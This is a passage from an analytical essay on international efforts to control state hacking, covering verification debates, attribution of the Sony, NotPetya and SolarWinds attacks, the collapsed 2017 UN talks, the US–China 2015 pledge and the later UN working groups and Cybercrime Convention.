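Twenty-seven states had endorsed the code by 2026, including the United States, Germany and Japan. Israel and India, where important sellers are based, do not take part. On 11 November 2026 fourteen governments, including the United States, adopted a second text, this one with guidelines for companies. Representatives of 43 countries attended the conference (Martin, 2026, *Britain, France set out first guidelines for commercial hacking firms*). The guidelines call on companies to vet their customers,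 build in technical safeguards and stop sales where serious misuse is a credible risk, but they carry no penalties. The campaign group Access Now had wanted mandatory switches for disabling a tool remotely (Starks, 2026, *Industry guidelines for offensive cyber tools unveiled through international Pall Mall Process*).

It is too early to judge the guidelines, and there is little evidence for judging the 2025 code. Allison Pytlak, who runs the Stimson Center's cyber programme, told Starks that countries were acting at home but that nobody had a coherent way to track what they were doing. *International Cybersecurity Thermometer inches higher in 2026*, from the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, an industry group, cites a Ukrainian study that found little evidence of any signatory changing its behaviour. Governments could improve reporting without solving any technical problem, since they already know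 how many licences they grant and refuse. Alexandra Paulus, a researcher at the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, doubts that they will accept being held to account. She told Panagiotopoulos that states with weaker intelligence agencies regard the tools they buy as important to their national security.

### Whether the obstacle is permanent

Pall Mall and Wassenaar both concern trade. *Why Are There No Cyber Arms Control Agreements?* (Borghard and Lonergan, 2018) makes the best-known argument that states cannot limit the weapons themselves. Borghard and Lonergan were both fellows at the US Army Cyber Institute when they wrote it.

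Borghard and Lonergan begin with the problem of measurement. Rivals negotiating a balance have to know roughly how strong each side is, but nobody can count weapons that their owners can regenerate at will and that often work only against particular targets. Borghard and Lonergan think the skill of a state's hackers might be easier to gauge, but they see no practical way to limit it, especially when much of it is in private hands.

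Their second point is that methods of attacking networks change quickly and with little warning, so a treaty that listed them could be out of date before anyone signed it. New nuclear weapons, by contrast, took years to develop, often in view of the other side, which gave governments time to adjust their agreements. AI models that find software flaws have probably strengthened this point since 2018.

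On detection, they argue that inspectors would need access to all of a government's networks, which no state would grant. That leaves spying. They note that a satellite can photograph a missile base without touching it, but a state has to break into a rival's network to look inside. The rival cannot tell whether the intruder is checking compliance, stealing secrets or preparing an attack, so verification could start the crisis that the treaty was meant to prevent. Even if a breach were proven, the injured state would be unsure how to respond in proportion, perhaps long after the event.

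The detection argument is the strongest of these because it does not depend on how a treaty defines its terms. But Borghard and Lonergan reason from the nature of the technology and have no failed negotiation to cite. They also assume throughout that the treaty would limit arsenals, and even they think confidence-building measures could help.

Maurer answered such sceptics in *Why Cyber Arms Control Is Not a Lost Cause* (The National Interest, 2018), which points out that nuclear verification looked just as hopeless in 1946. That year's American proposal, the Baruch Plan, would have put the world's uranium under an international authority, because its drafters saw no other way to catch a cheat. The Soviet Union refused. Three years later, American aircraft carrying radiation sensors detected the first Soviet nuclear test. In 1958 scientists from both sides concluded that seismic sensors could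 direct inspectors to suspicious events, so that they would not have to search a whole country. The sensors could not yet settle doubts about small underground explosions, and the Soviet Union resisted the inspections that could have settled them. The test ban of 1963 therefore covered only the atmosphere, the oceans and outer space. A ban that included underground tests, with inspections, followed in 1996.

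Satellites took a similar course. Engineers imagined them in 1946, but early attempts to transmit pictures from orbit produced blurred images. In the late 1950s the CIA resorted to dropping canisters of film by parachute. The United States also had to create new agencies to interpret the images. Maurer concludes that people built nuclear verification piece by piece, and that the early sceptics mistook the limits of the tools of their time for permanent ones.

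This is good history and a fair warning against saying "never", but it is weaker as a forecast. Nuclear explosions shake the ground, so the scientists of 1958 were trying to get better at detecting a signal they knew existed. An exploit stored on a disk gives off no comparable signal. Exploits in use do leave traces in network traffic and on the machines they attack, and defenders have become much better at finding them. Maurer's history therefore offers more hope for monitoring attacks than for monitoring arsenals. The 1963 treaty is perhaps his most useful example, since the parties banned the tests they could detect and left the rest for later.

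### What depends on the limit

The Stimson study similarly recommends regulating behaviour and its outcomes in cyber security instead of trying to define the technology. Its model is the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013. That treaty lists weapons, but its central duty is to assess what the buyer is likely to do with them. The study also compares hacking tools with biological agents. Research on a defence against a disease can look practically identical to research on a weapon, and existing inspection methods cannot verify the intention that separates them.

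The table applies the main difficulties with code to three possible rules.

| Feature of code | Ceiling on exploits held | Licences for selling hacking tools | Ban on an effect, such as disabling a hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies cost almost nothing | Deleting one copy proves little | A customer may leak or resell the tool | The number of copies is irrelevant |
| Development leaves few outward signs | Inspectors would have to search every network | Officials can examine a company's staff, contracts and customers | The hospital notices the effect |
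| The same exploit tests and attacks | An extra exploit may be defensive | Officials can ask who the customer is | Staff can see the harm, but may have to rule out an accident |
| Disclosure can ruin an exploit | A rival can repair the flaw or copy the exploit | The seller shows its product to its own government, not to a rival | The hospital examines its own machines |

The features in the first column are facts about code, or nearly so, and no treaty can change them. They also apply to other valuable files, including the numbers that make up an AI model. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study of how governments have handled nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, finds that nonphysical assets are far harder to govern than physical ones. Effective governance systems have tended to focus on whatever physical assets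 were available.

These facts make a cap on arsenals nearly impossible to verify with any existing inspection method. They make rules on sales only somewhat harder to enforce, and officials can reduce that difficulty with better reporting and more staff. The lack of a definition was also partly a choice. Wassenaar's members eventually agreed on wording that most of the industry could accept, and the Pall Mall governments found they did not need a definition because they were writing about use.

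A ban on effects has its own weaknesses. Like norm (f) on critical infrastructure, it permits any amount of preparation. The Arms Trade Treaty also shows that regulating behaviour does not guarantee compliance. The treaty is legally binding and had 113 parties in early 2024, but the Stimson study finds its implementation lacking: fewer states report their transfers, and more of those that do keep their reports private. A hospital's own records, like the grid operator's, also might not show which state, if any, was behind an attack.

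## 2014 to 2021: attribution and the failed talks of 2017

To find out who was behind an attack on a hospital or a power grid, investigators must trace it through machines that belong to other people, often in several countries. Governments and security companies became much better at this between 2014 and 2021, and governments accused other states more often and in larger groups. But UN talks collapsed in 2017 over how a victim may lawfully respond to a state that attacks it.

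### Machines, people and states

Herbert Lin, in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, points out that "who did it?" can refer to the machine that sent the attack, the person at the keyboard, or the party that is ultimately responsible. He imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from the home computer of Karen, an 84-year-old in Arkansas. George, a Chinese citizen who belongs to a Russian crime group, has hijacked her computer from a keyboard in Greece. The head of the group recently had dinner with a friend in the FSB, Russia's security service, who complained about some activity at the San Francisco facility. Neither of them mentioned hacking.

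Finding the machines is mostly technical work. Logs on the attacked computer show the internet address of Karen's machine, her internet provider can identify who was using that address, and her machine may hold traces of the connection from Greece. Investigators may be unable to trace the attack further if the provider has already deleted its records. If Karen lived abroad, they would need help from foreign police or would have to break into her computer themselves. Attackers can also use tools such as Tor, which encrypts traffic and relays it through computers around the world.

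Tracing an attack to a computer doesn't prove who was using it. To identify the people responsible, analysts look at the language settings in malicious code, the hours when the attackers work, the tools they reuse and the targets they choose, according to *Redline Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. FireEye said it never had a "smoking gun" and relied on many small clues collected over time. Attackers can plant false clues to frame someone else, though the company thought human error would often expose them.

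In 2013 Mandiant answered all three of Lin's questions in one case. It traced years of theft from companies first to a set of control servers, then to a hacker called "ugly gorilla", whom it identified as Wang Dong, and finally to Unit 61398 of the Chinese army.

Whether a state is responsible is partly a legal question. Under the usual rules, a state is responsible for its own soldiers and officials, and for other people who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. If Wang Dong was a serving soldier, China was responsible for what he did on duty. George's case is much harder, because nobody could tell from a log file whether a complaint over dinner amounted to an instruction. In 2015 the United Nations experts wrote that states "must not use proxies" to commit wrongful acts, but they did not say how close the connection between state and proxy has to be.

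### Why governments withhold evidence

Some of the best evidence of who carried out a cyberattack comes from spying. Lin notes that American investigators reportedly traced the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures to North Korea partly with monitoring tools they had already placed in networks the attackers might use. Publishing what such tools recorded would help North Korea find and remove them, which would make the next attack harder to trace.

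Governments that blame another state for a cyberattack often ask others to take their word for it. Alex Grigsby (2015), in *The 2015 GGE Report*, called the American approach "trust us" and thought the United States might have to show more evidence in future. The UN experts had just written that states should substantiate their accusations. According to Grigsby, they added this at the last minute at Russia's request, which puzzled him because China was usually the one demanding proof. The wording is weak because the experts only "noted" that accusers should give evidence, while in the same paragraph they say that states "must" meet their legal obligations for acts attributable to them.

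The United States, Britain, France and the Netherlands have since resisted any legal standard of evidence, arguing that public attribution is a political decision. Kristen Eichensehr (2020), in *The Law and Politics of Cyberattack Attribution*, accepts that a victim may stay silent. But she thinks a state that accuses another should be legally required to publish enough evidence for others to cross-check the claim. Security companies could then compare that evidence with their own data. This would work well for malicious code and server addresses, but badly where the decisive evidence is an intercepted conversation, because outsiders would have nothing to compare it with.

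### Sony, NotPetya and SolarWinds

Three cases show what did and did not improve. In November 2014 hackers wiped computers at Sony Pictures and published its internal files, shortly before the studio was due to release a comedy about killing North Korea's leader. In June 2017 NotPetya, malicious code disguised as ransomware, spread from Ukraine and destroyed data at companies around the world. In 2020 hackers hid code in an update to network software from the American firm SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the update, and the hackers chose to spy on far fewer of them.

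| Attack | When it became public | Formal accusation | States that joined | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony | November 2014 | 19 December 2014, against North Korea | The United States made the accusation alone | American sanctions in January 2015; charges against a North Korean programmer in 2018 |
| NotPetya | June 2017 | 15 February 2018, against the Russian military | Britain, the United States and Denmark, then Australia, Canada, New Zealand and others | American sanctions in March 2018; EU sanctions and American charges against six Russian officers in 2020 |
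| SolarWinds | December 2020 | 15 April 2021, against the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service | Britain, Canada and Australia backed the finding; the EU and NATO expressed solidarity | American sanctions; the United States expelled ten Russian diplomats |

Governments did not get faster at attributing cyberattacks. The United States accused North Korea within four weeks of the Sony attack becoming public, but it took nearly eight months to accuse Russia over NotPetya and four months over SolarWinds. Two days after NotPetya struck, Adam Segal wrote in *The Development of Cyber Norms at the United Nations Ends in Deadlock* that suspicion of Moscow was "still highly speculative".

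The main change was that more governments were willing to sign attributions, and they gave more detail. Many specialists had doubted the Sony finding because the FBI published so little, whereas the 2020 charges over NotPetya named six officers and their unit. According to Chimène Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment*, the United States issued more than a dozen indictments between 2014 and 2018 that implicated China, Iran, Russia or North Korea in malicious cyber activity, ten of them in 2018. An indictment gives outsiders more to examine than a press statement does, but the accused seldom go to court, so courts seldom test the evidence.

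Naming the attacker also had effects that governments did not control. Eichensehr recounts that after the White House blamed the Russian military for NotPetya, insurers used act-of-war exclusions to refuse claims from companies that had lost hundreds of millions of dollars. It is less clear that the accusations deterred anyone, since Russian hackers were inside SolarWinds' software two years after the NotPetya sanctions. Correctly attributing the SolarWinds operation did not establish a breach of the UN norms, because the operation was mainly espionage, which the norms do not cover.

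### The disputed paragraph of 2017

The fifth Group of Governmental Experts had members from 25 states and ended its last scheduled session on 23 June 2017, four days before the NotPetya attack. Its chairman, the German diplomat Karsten Geier, later described its work in the United Nations' *First Committee 19th meeting* (2017). The experts had largely agreed on practical advice, including a template for judging an incident's severity, procedures for notifying another state, and guidance on choosing emergency contacts. But they could not agree on parts of international law or on what the UN should do next, and without consensus they could not publish any of this advice.

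The talks broke down over paragraph 34 of the draft report, according to François Delerue, in *The Codification of the International Law Applicable to Cyber Operations*. It dealt with three areas of law:

- Self-defence, which Article 51 of the UN Charter allows a state to exercise, by force if necessary, after an armed attack. Few cyber operations would be serious enough to count as one.
- Countermeasures, which are acts that would normally be unlawful but that a state may take against a wrongdoer to make it stop. A victim might hack back, for example, to disable the server that is attacking it.
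- International humanitarian law, also called the laws of armed conflict, which governs how people may fight once a war has begun.

In 2015 the experts had avoided all three disputes with careful wording. They recalled that the Charter "applies in its entirety", which covers Article 51 without naming it, and they noted the right of states "to take measures consistent with international law". They also listed the principles of humanity, necessity, proportionality and distinction, which come from humanitarian law, but did not mention that body of law.

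This time the United States wanted the experts to state explicitly the lawful responses to an attack. In *Explanation of Position at the Conclusion of the 2016-2017 UN Group*, Michele Markoff (2017) blamed "a few participants" for refusing. She argued that a report that discussed peaceful settlement of disputes but left out these responses would neither deter attackers nor reassure other countries that the responses had legal limits. She concluded that the objectors believed their states were free to pursue political ends in cyberspace without constraint.

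Cuba gave its reasons the same day. Its expert said that the draft treated malicious use of computers as equivalent to an armed attack, and that applying humanitarian law would legitimise "a scenario of war and military actions". Cuba feared that powerful states would claim a right to respond unilaterally to a cyber attack with force or sanctions, and wanted disputes to go through multilateral channels.

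Russia's objection was more directly about attribution. Andrey Krutskikh said that states should not have a permissive system of countermeasures and self-defence until they had reliable technical and legal means of attribution, according to *Back to Square One?*, an analysis from CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia. The analysis says he also wanted states to treat cyber attacks as equal to armed attacks, which would have made self-defence easier to invoke. China reportedly opposed the paragraph too, but published no explanation.

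The objections were legally weak. Michael Schmitt and Liis Vihul, who edited a well-known manual on the law of cyber operations, answered them in *International Cyber Law Politicized* (Just Security, 2017). The International Court of Justice has held that self-defence applies whatever weapon the attacker uses. Humanitarian law binds both sides however a war began, so applying it does not make the war legitimate. The difficulty of attribution does not remove the right to respond, because the law already puts the risk of error on the responding state. A state that takes countermeasures against the wrong country breaks the law, even if its mistake was reasonable.

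But Cuba also had a political worry about who would use these rights. Schmitt and Vihul acknowledge that states such as Cuba may lack the means to identify an attacker reliably. A right to retaliate is most useful to a state that can identify its attackers and has the power to respond, and in 2017 the United States was better placed than any other state to do both. Advances in American attribution may therefore have made agreement harder by making retaliation more likely.

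### Obstruction or irreconcilable interests

Grigsby (2017), in *The Year in Review*, describes two explanations that circulated that year for the failure. One was that the experts had settled about 95% of the report when Cuba refused to agree at the last moment. The other was that the talks were bound to fail because China, Russia and the United States had incompatible views of conflict in cyberspace.

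Geier's account partly supports the obstruction story. He kept looking for a compromise for weeks after the final session and proposed an extra informal meeting. An "overwhelming majority" of the experts said they could work on his terms, but the group needed consensus, so one member could make it fail.

Yet Geier also warned the committee that the divisions were "real, deeply held and worrisome", and they had a long history. China had blocked references to humanitarian law in the 2013 report. Two years later, according to Segal, its representative proposed deleting every reference to international law. The 2015 group almost failed over the same subject, according to an analysis in The Cipher Brief, a security news site. The analysis traces Russian and Chinese fears to the American interventions in Serbia and Iraq, and quotes a Chinese negotiator's complaint in 2015 that the United States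 does what it likes and calls it self-defence. Chinese officials also said privately that they did not want to commit to a position on how the law applied while their cyber capabilities lagged behind America's.

An American choice also contributed to the failure. In 2015 the United States had accepted vague wording and got a report. In 2017 Markoff said that a report without a clear position on these laws would send a "destabilizing signal", so she preferred no report to another vague one. Cuba alone could have blocked the text Washington wanted, but Washington also rejected the vaguer kind of text that Cuba was more likely to accept.

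Later events mostly support the second explanation. A new expert group did agree in 2021 on a sentence saying that humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, so at least part of the disagreement was over wording. But the report from separate talks among all UN members, which finished in July 2025, contained no explicit language on humanitarian law. One speaker in a later UN debate called the omission "especially regrettable".

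Attribution was a real but secondary cause of the talks' failure. Krutskikh's demand for reliable attribution gave Russia a respectable reason to refuse, and for states with weak intelligence services the worry was probably sincere. But even perfect attribution would not have removed the fear of American retaliation or resolved Russia's older complaint, which appears in the PIR Center's *International Information Security and Russia's National Interests*, that other states preferred soft law to binding rules.

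### Proposals for an independent attribution body

If the problem was that few countries could identify attackers and others did not trust their findings, an obvious remedy was to have a neutral party identify them. Microsoft proposed an international body that would investigate major attacks and publish evidence of which state was responsible. In 2017 it compared the body's role to that of the IAEA. Delerue notes that Microsoft also commissioned a study of the idea from RAND.

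The need was real because investigators have no standard method for weighing evidence and no common scale for expressing confidence, so "highly likely" can mean different things in two reports about the same attack. A state without a strong intelligence service must either believe the United States or suspend judgement.

States did not create the body, mainly because of secrecy. The Cipher Brief called the comparison with the IAEA "nonsensical" because attribution often depends on intelligence that the United States and Britain will not share. Without that intelligence, the body might reach weaker conclusions than the governments it was supposed to check. If the body did receive it, rival states with staff there could learn how the Americans had obtained it. The IAEA avoids much of this problem because its inspectors can collect their own evidence at plants that the host has agreed to open.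 Investigators of a cyber attack would want to examine the networks of the accused state's intelligence agencies, and no state has offered that access.

Governments probably also wanted to control when they made accusations. A state may prefer to stay silent about an attack during trade talks, but an independent body might publish its findings anyway. This helps explain why the governments with the best evidence were not keen on such a body, although they stood to gain from more credible accusations.

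Eichensehr thinks an independent body would be useful alongside the existing attributors but not in place of them, because accusations are more likely to serve their purpose when several governments, companies and researchers can make them. A modest version that used only victims' logs and companies' data would be technically possible, but it would be better at identifying machines and tools than at establishing who gave the orders.

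The Cipher Brief recommended instead that perhaps a dozen like-minded states agree on attributions and impose penalties together. The joint statements on NotPetya and SolarWinds were a step in that direction, but China and Russia had no more reason to trust a group of American allies than to trust the United States.

### The US–China pledge on commercial espionage

The difficulties look different where two rivals agreed on a specific rule and outsiders could count something related to it. On 25 September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that their governments would not hack to steal intellectual property for economic advantage, or knowingly help others do so. The pledge was narrow, since each country could still steal the other's military and diplomatic secrets. It followed heavy American pressure. The Justice Department had charged five Chinese officers in May 2014, and in the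 weeks before the summit newspapers reported that the White House was preparing sanctions.

The pledge contained no inspection system, but security companies were already watching Chinese hackers. For *Redline Drawn*, published nine months later, FireEye reviewed the activity of 72 groups that it suspected of operating from China or supporting Chinese state interests. It used its investigations of break-ins, its monitoring of customers' networks and data from its security products. It counted a compromise when a group entered a victim's network remotely. It found 262 compromises between early 2013 and mid-2016, of which 182 affected organisations in the United States and 80 affected those in 25 other countries.

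FireEye's monthly count of intrusions fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016, according to FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016). Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) reported that security executives and government advisers had concluded that China appeared to be keeping its promise.

The decline was probably real, at least among the kinds of organisation that FireEye protected. FireEye could see only some of the intrusions, so its count would also have fallen if the hackers had become stealthier. But for the count to fall from 70 to five while the true number of intrusions stayed the same, the share that FireEye detected would have had to shrink about fourteenfold in two years, which is hard to believe.

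The decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge. FireEye attributed it to several causes, including Xi's reorganisation of the armed forces, his campaign against officials' private use of state resources, public exposure of Chinese hackers, and American pressure. It regarded the pledge as only "one point amongst dramatic changes". Activity dropped further just before Xi's visit to Washington, possibly to avoid embarrassing him. Nobody can tell from these figures what would have happened without a pledge.

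Some of the hackers may have switched targets. Kurt Baumgartner of the Russian security firm Kaspersky Lab told Reuters that groups using Chinese-language tools had shifted their attacks to Russian government agencies and technology firms, and to targets in India, Japan and South Korea. One group appeared to have stopped a spree of attacks on American energy companies.

FireEye was also counting intrusions, which did not necessarily breach the pledge. Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. One group collected data on navigation software at an American technology company. The pledge allowed this theft if the data was for guiding missiles, but not if it was for a Chinese competitor. FireEye wrote that it could not tell which without seeing how the thieves eventually used the data. It also doubted that the Chinese government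 directed all 72 groups to the same degree, since they seemed to include soldiers, contractors, patriotic volunteers and some criminals.

By June 2017 China had made similar promises to Britain, Australia, Canada and the G20, but the confidence of 2016 did not last. In December 2018 the United States charged two Chinese men with working alongside China's Ministry of State Security to steal from at least 45 technology companies and government agencies. American and British officials said the campaign violated the 2015 commitments, and China denied the charges. In July 2021 American prosecutors charged four more people over thefts between 2011 and 2018, a period that began well before the 2015 pledge.

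The 2018 case shows another weakness in counting intrusions. Prosecutors said the hackers had broken into firms that manage computer systems for other companies, and used that access to reach the customers. One such intrusion can yield more secrets than dozens of ordinary ones, so the number of intrusions could fall while the amount stolen rose.

### Catching an act and verifying a capability

One good trail of evidence may be enough to support an accusation about an attack or a theft. Verifying a limit on capabilities requires confidence about what a state has not built, or has built but not yet used, and no victim can supply evidence of that. Governments eventually knew which Russian unit had released NotPetya, but they did not learn from this what other code the unit had.

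Evidence about conduct can even mislead observers about capability. China was strengthening its cyber forces while FireEye's count of Chinese intrusions fell, so an observer who judged its strength by the number of attacks would have wrongly concluded that it was declining. In May 2015 China's defence ministry said it would speed up development of a cyber force, and that December Xi's reorganisation raised cyber operations to the same level as other branches of the military. FireEye thought the hackers who remained active were more focused and still successful.

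Timing also matters more for a limit on capabilities than for a rule about conduct. NotPetya did most of its damage within hours, and the formal accusation came nearly eight months later. That delay is tolerable for a rule about conduct because a government can still impose sanctions or bring charges years after an attack. An accusation that took eight months would be useless for a limit with a breakout time of 90 days.

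## 2018 to 2026: rival UN groups and a permanent forum

After the expert talks collapsed in 2017, the United States and Russia each proposed a new UN group on its own terms, and in 2018 the other members approved both. A single process later replaced the two groups, and a permanent forum then replaced that process. States spent much of these eight years arguing about who should attend, who should preside and what each session should discuss, and they never negotiated a limit on capabilities.

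### The votes of 2018

Russia wanted an Open-Ended Working Group (OEWG), which any UN member could join. The United States wanted another small Group of Governmental Experts. The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved both proposals that November, voting 109 to 45 for the Russian text and 139 to 11 for the American one, according to the United Nations' *First Committee Approves 27 Texts, Including 2 Proposing New Groups*. The UN has 193 members, so at least 55 countries voted for both. Indonesia and Singapore were among them and said the groups could work side by side.

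The sponsors were more critical. The American delegate said that the Russian text imposed a list of norms that many states could not accept, and other speakers complained that it distorted the earlier expert reports it quoted. Russia's delegate called another expert group a waste of resources that would serve narrow Western interests. China's delegate wondered whether countries that had voted against the open group would get "tickets" to attend it.

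In December the full Assembly approved the Russian group by 119 votes to 46, with 14 abstentions. According to the United Nations voting record, every member of the European Union voted no, along with the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia. China, India, Indonesia and South Africa voted yes.

Both texts concerned norms and cooperation, so the dispute was mostly about the format. Russia's fairness argument was reasonable, because a 25-member expert group left out 168 countries that its conclusions were meant to guide. Russia could also expect more support in a larger group. An article for the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, warned that only the largest UN missions had enough staff to follow both groups, that governments would take each issue to whichever group suited them, and that consensus would be much harder to reach among 193 states than among 25.

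The last of these fears proved wrong, at least at first. Both groups issued consensus reports in 2021 and reaffirmed the eleven norms of 2015. The experts added guidance on how to carry out each norm. The OEWG reached consensus partly by moving disputed proposals into a separate summary that its chairman issued on his own authority. Each sponsor's desire for its own group to succeed probably also helped.

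### The second working group and its directory

Russia secured a second OEWG, for 2021–2025, before the first one finished. Burhan Gafoor, a diplomat from Singapore, chaired the new group. Russia was fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine for most of that period, but the group still agreed on three annual reports and a final one. Severe distrust narrowed what states could agree on, but it did not stop them from meeting or agreeing on texts.

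The most concrete result was a directory of contacts. Each participating government names a diplomat and a technical official whom other governments can reach in an emergency. If servers in one country are disrupting a hospital network in another, the victim's technical contact can send the servers' addresses and the times of the attack to a named counterpart, while the diplomats make sure nobody mistakes a criminal attack for a military one. In March 2025 the UN ran exercises over four days so officials could practise both roles. Zimbabwe later called the directory one of the group's most practical achievements, at a meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026).

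The directory makes it easier to act on the norm about helping a state under attack, because that state now knows whom to ask. It resembles the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963 more than an inspection system. It is voluntary, and a contact who is asked about their own government's hackers can choose not to answer.

Meanwhile the sponsors competed over what should replace the group when it expired. In October 2022 a Russian-led resolution on the future forum won 112 votes, and a French and Egyptian proposal for a non-binding "programme of action" won 157. Under that proposal, countries would regularly complete a survey on how they were carrying out the norms. *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart, 2026) notes that most states supported both sides' resolutions on the forum even though the texts contradicted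 each other in places. Many governments evidently cared more about having a forum than about who designed it.

On 11 July 2025 the group adopted its final report by consensus and agreed to create a permanent forum. To reach consensus, negotiators removed a paragraph from an earlier draft, at China's insistence, suggesting that states are responsible for proxies operating from their territory. In the final report, UN members recalled that "a number of States are developing ICT capabilities for military purposes", almost the same words the experts had used in 2015.

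### Russia's draft convention

In 2023 Russia gave the OEWG an outline of the treaty it had wanted for years. The United Nations' *Letter dated 15 May 2023 from the Permanent Representatives* (2023) lists Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria as co-sponsors.

Russia's treaty outline, the *Updated Concept of the Convention of the United Nations*, mentions verification in a single paragraph near the end. It says that the treaty should include "mechanisms to verify the implementation of its provisions by States", under UN auspices and with respect for sovereign equality. Its examples, regular review conferences and permanent bodies in which all parties take part, are meetings that would not give anyone access to a network or a laboratory. The outline leaves everything else to the negotiators. That alone is not a serious flaw, because the long verification rules of the Chemical Weapons Convention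 also took years to negotiate.

A bigger difficulty is that the outline contains hardly anything an inspector could check. It does not limit states' hacking tools or ban states from developing them. It would turn most of the eleven norms into legal duties, several of them almost word for word, and add older Russian themes, such as a ban on using networks to interfere in another state's internal affairs. The closest it comes to limiting capabilities is a rule against building hidden functions into technology products. A laboratory could examine a router for such functions but could not prove that it had found them all.

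The outline is more specific about accusations. States could not accuse one another of cyber attacks without substantiation, in particular to justify sanctions. Russia (2024) told the OEWG that a treaty would "settle the issue of political attribution". But the outline names no body to decide whether an accusation has enough evidence. Accusations are public, so it would be easy to tell when a state had made one, but attacks would be as hard to prove as before. Pavlova and her co-authors think the clause would set a standard of proof high enough to shield state-backed hackers. Valentin Weber adds in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Dangers of a New Russian Proposal for a UN Convention* that Russia's own accusations have been the ones lacking evidence.

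Pavlova and colleagues also suspect that Russia hoped for a ban on particular "cyber weapons" that Western governments would obey and Moscow would not. The 2023 text doesn't support that suspicion because it contains no such ban, though negotiators could have added one later. In March 2023 the Russian Mission to the UN made a similar accusation against opponents of a treaty, saying that they "want to keep their hands free in information space".

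It is unclear how many countries want a treaty. Russia said that most did, while Pavlova and her co-authors say that most opposed it. By May 2026 Russia had not asked the Assembly to vote on opening negotiations, so there was no count of support. Russia had four co-sponsors, which is few for a country whose resolutions regularly win more than 100 votes, but Pavlova and her co-authors still warn that it might be able to win the simple majority needed to start talks.

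### The Global Mechanism

States outlined the permanent forum in an annex to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the open-ended working group* (2024), a year before they agreed to create it. The forum, called the Global Mechanism, decides by consensus, so any member can block a decision. It works in five-year cycles. In each of the first four years, all members meet in a plenary session, and two thematic groups also meet. In the fifth year, a review conference can change how the forum works, but the forum continues even if the conference fails. The chair changes every two years. The first is Egriselda López of El Salvador, who also co-chairs the UN's new dialogue on AI governance.

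The thematic groups are supposed to be smaller and more technical than the plenary. One deals with threats to critical infrastructure and the other with helping countries acquire the skills to protect it. They are due to meet for the first time on 7–11 December 2026.

The opening session, in March 2026, went badly. According to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*, Russia began by disputing how López had been nominated. The longest argument was over who should appoint the leaders of the thematic groups. López proposed to choose them herself after consulting members, and the EU, Japan, Egypt, Nigeria and others agreed. Russia, China, Iran and Cuba wanted every appointment to need consensus. Iran pointed out that an early draft had given the chair this power and negotiators had deliberately removed it. The session ended without settling the appointment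 dispute or the agenda for July.

López then made the appointments anyway, choosing Australia and Egypt for the first group and Malaysia and the Netherlands for the second. *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security*, a summary by the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), reports that Nicaragua and Venezuela still objected at the July plenary. But delegates adopted the agendas for 2026 and 2027 without objection.

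The plenary, on 20–24 July, consisted mostly of national statements. Romania recalled that a week earlier it had joined other governments in condemning cyber attacks by groups under Russian control. According to NAIIS, a Russian association for information security, Russia called for legally binding agreements and offered to help organise cyber exercises for developing countries under the UN. Pakistan came closest to asking for a limit. According to the UN transcript, its delegate called for "regulatory guardrails regarding offensive cyber capabilities" but did not suggest what the guardrails would restrict or how anyone would check them.

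EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* reports that 92 outside organisations applied for accreditation and that member states blocked 50 of them. A single state can block an applicant without giving a reason. López spoke to the objecting states, but they did not change their minds. All members agreed to these rules, which gives the objectors a procedural defence, and some states argue that the rules keep the discussion from becoming politicised.

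These exclusions make it harder to judge whether states keep to the norms, because many of the excluded applicants run networks or study attacks on them. The best public evidence on whether China kept its 2015 pledge against commercial hacking came from a security company that no government had appointed to collect it. A forum that keeps such organisations out has to rely on what governments choose to tell it about themselves and one another.

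### The Cybercrime Convention

While the norms from the security talks stayed voluntary, another UN committee produced a binding treaty. Russia had refused to join the Budapest Convention, the Council of Europe's 2001 cybercrime treaty, because it objected to a provision on foreign access to evidence in its territory. According to Just Security, Russia persuaded the General Assembly in December 2019 to start work on a global alternative. The Assembly adopted the UN Convention against Cybercrime on 24 December 2024, ending what *UN General Assembly adopts milestone cybercrime treaty* (Global Issues, 2024) describes as a five-year effort.

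Countries that join the treaty must criminalize acts such as hacking and online fraud and help one another obtain electronic evidence. The treaty is therefore aimed at people whom the police can arrest. It does not stop an intelligence agency from breaking into a foreign ministry, and it sets no limit on the tools a government may hold.

These duties are also fairly easy to check without searching secret networks. Anyone can read a country's criminal code to see whether it covers hacking, and a government that asks another for evidence knows whether it got an answer.

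The treaty is weak evidence that states accept binding rules whenever they share an enemy. The negotiating committee could decide by a two-thirds vote if consensus failed, which weakened the veto that had wrecked the expert talks. Pavlova and her co-authors also think the final deal owed more to tiredness than to agreement. Russia did not get what it wanted either. Its draft covered almost any offence involving technology, including "extremist" incitement, but the final text largely follows the Budapest Convention. Meduza's *Russia asked the UN for a treaty against ‘extremism’* reports that Russia plans to ratify the treaty with reservations.

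Since then the treaty has moved slowly. Propp (2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*) counts 96 signatories but only three of the 40 ratifications needed for it to take effect. The United States has not signed, which is a serious gap because much of the world's electronic evidence is under its jurisdiction. In January 2026 states failed to agree on rules of procedure. As in the Global Mechanism, the main dispute was over the role of outside organisations (Anjum and Abdalla 2026, *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?*). A meeting in January 2027 will discuss a protocol, and Russia and Egypt have already proposed adding more crimes.

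### Have the security talks stalled?

An article from the Russian International Affairs Council, a Moscow think tank, says progress has "stalled" and blames Western opposition, especially from the United States. It counts only legally binding rules as progress, and 25 years of talks have produced none.

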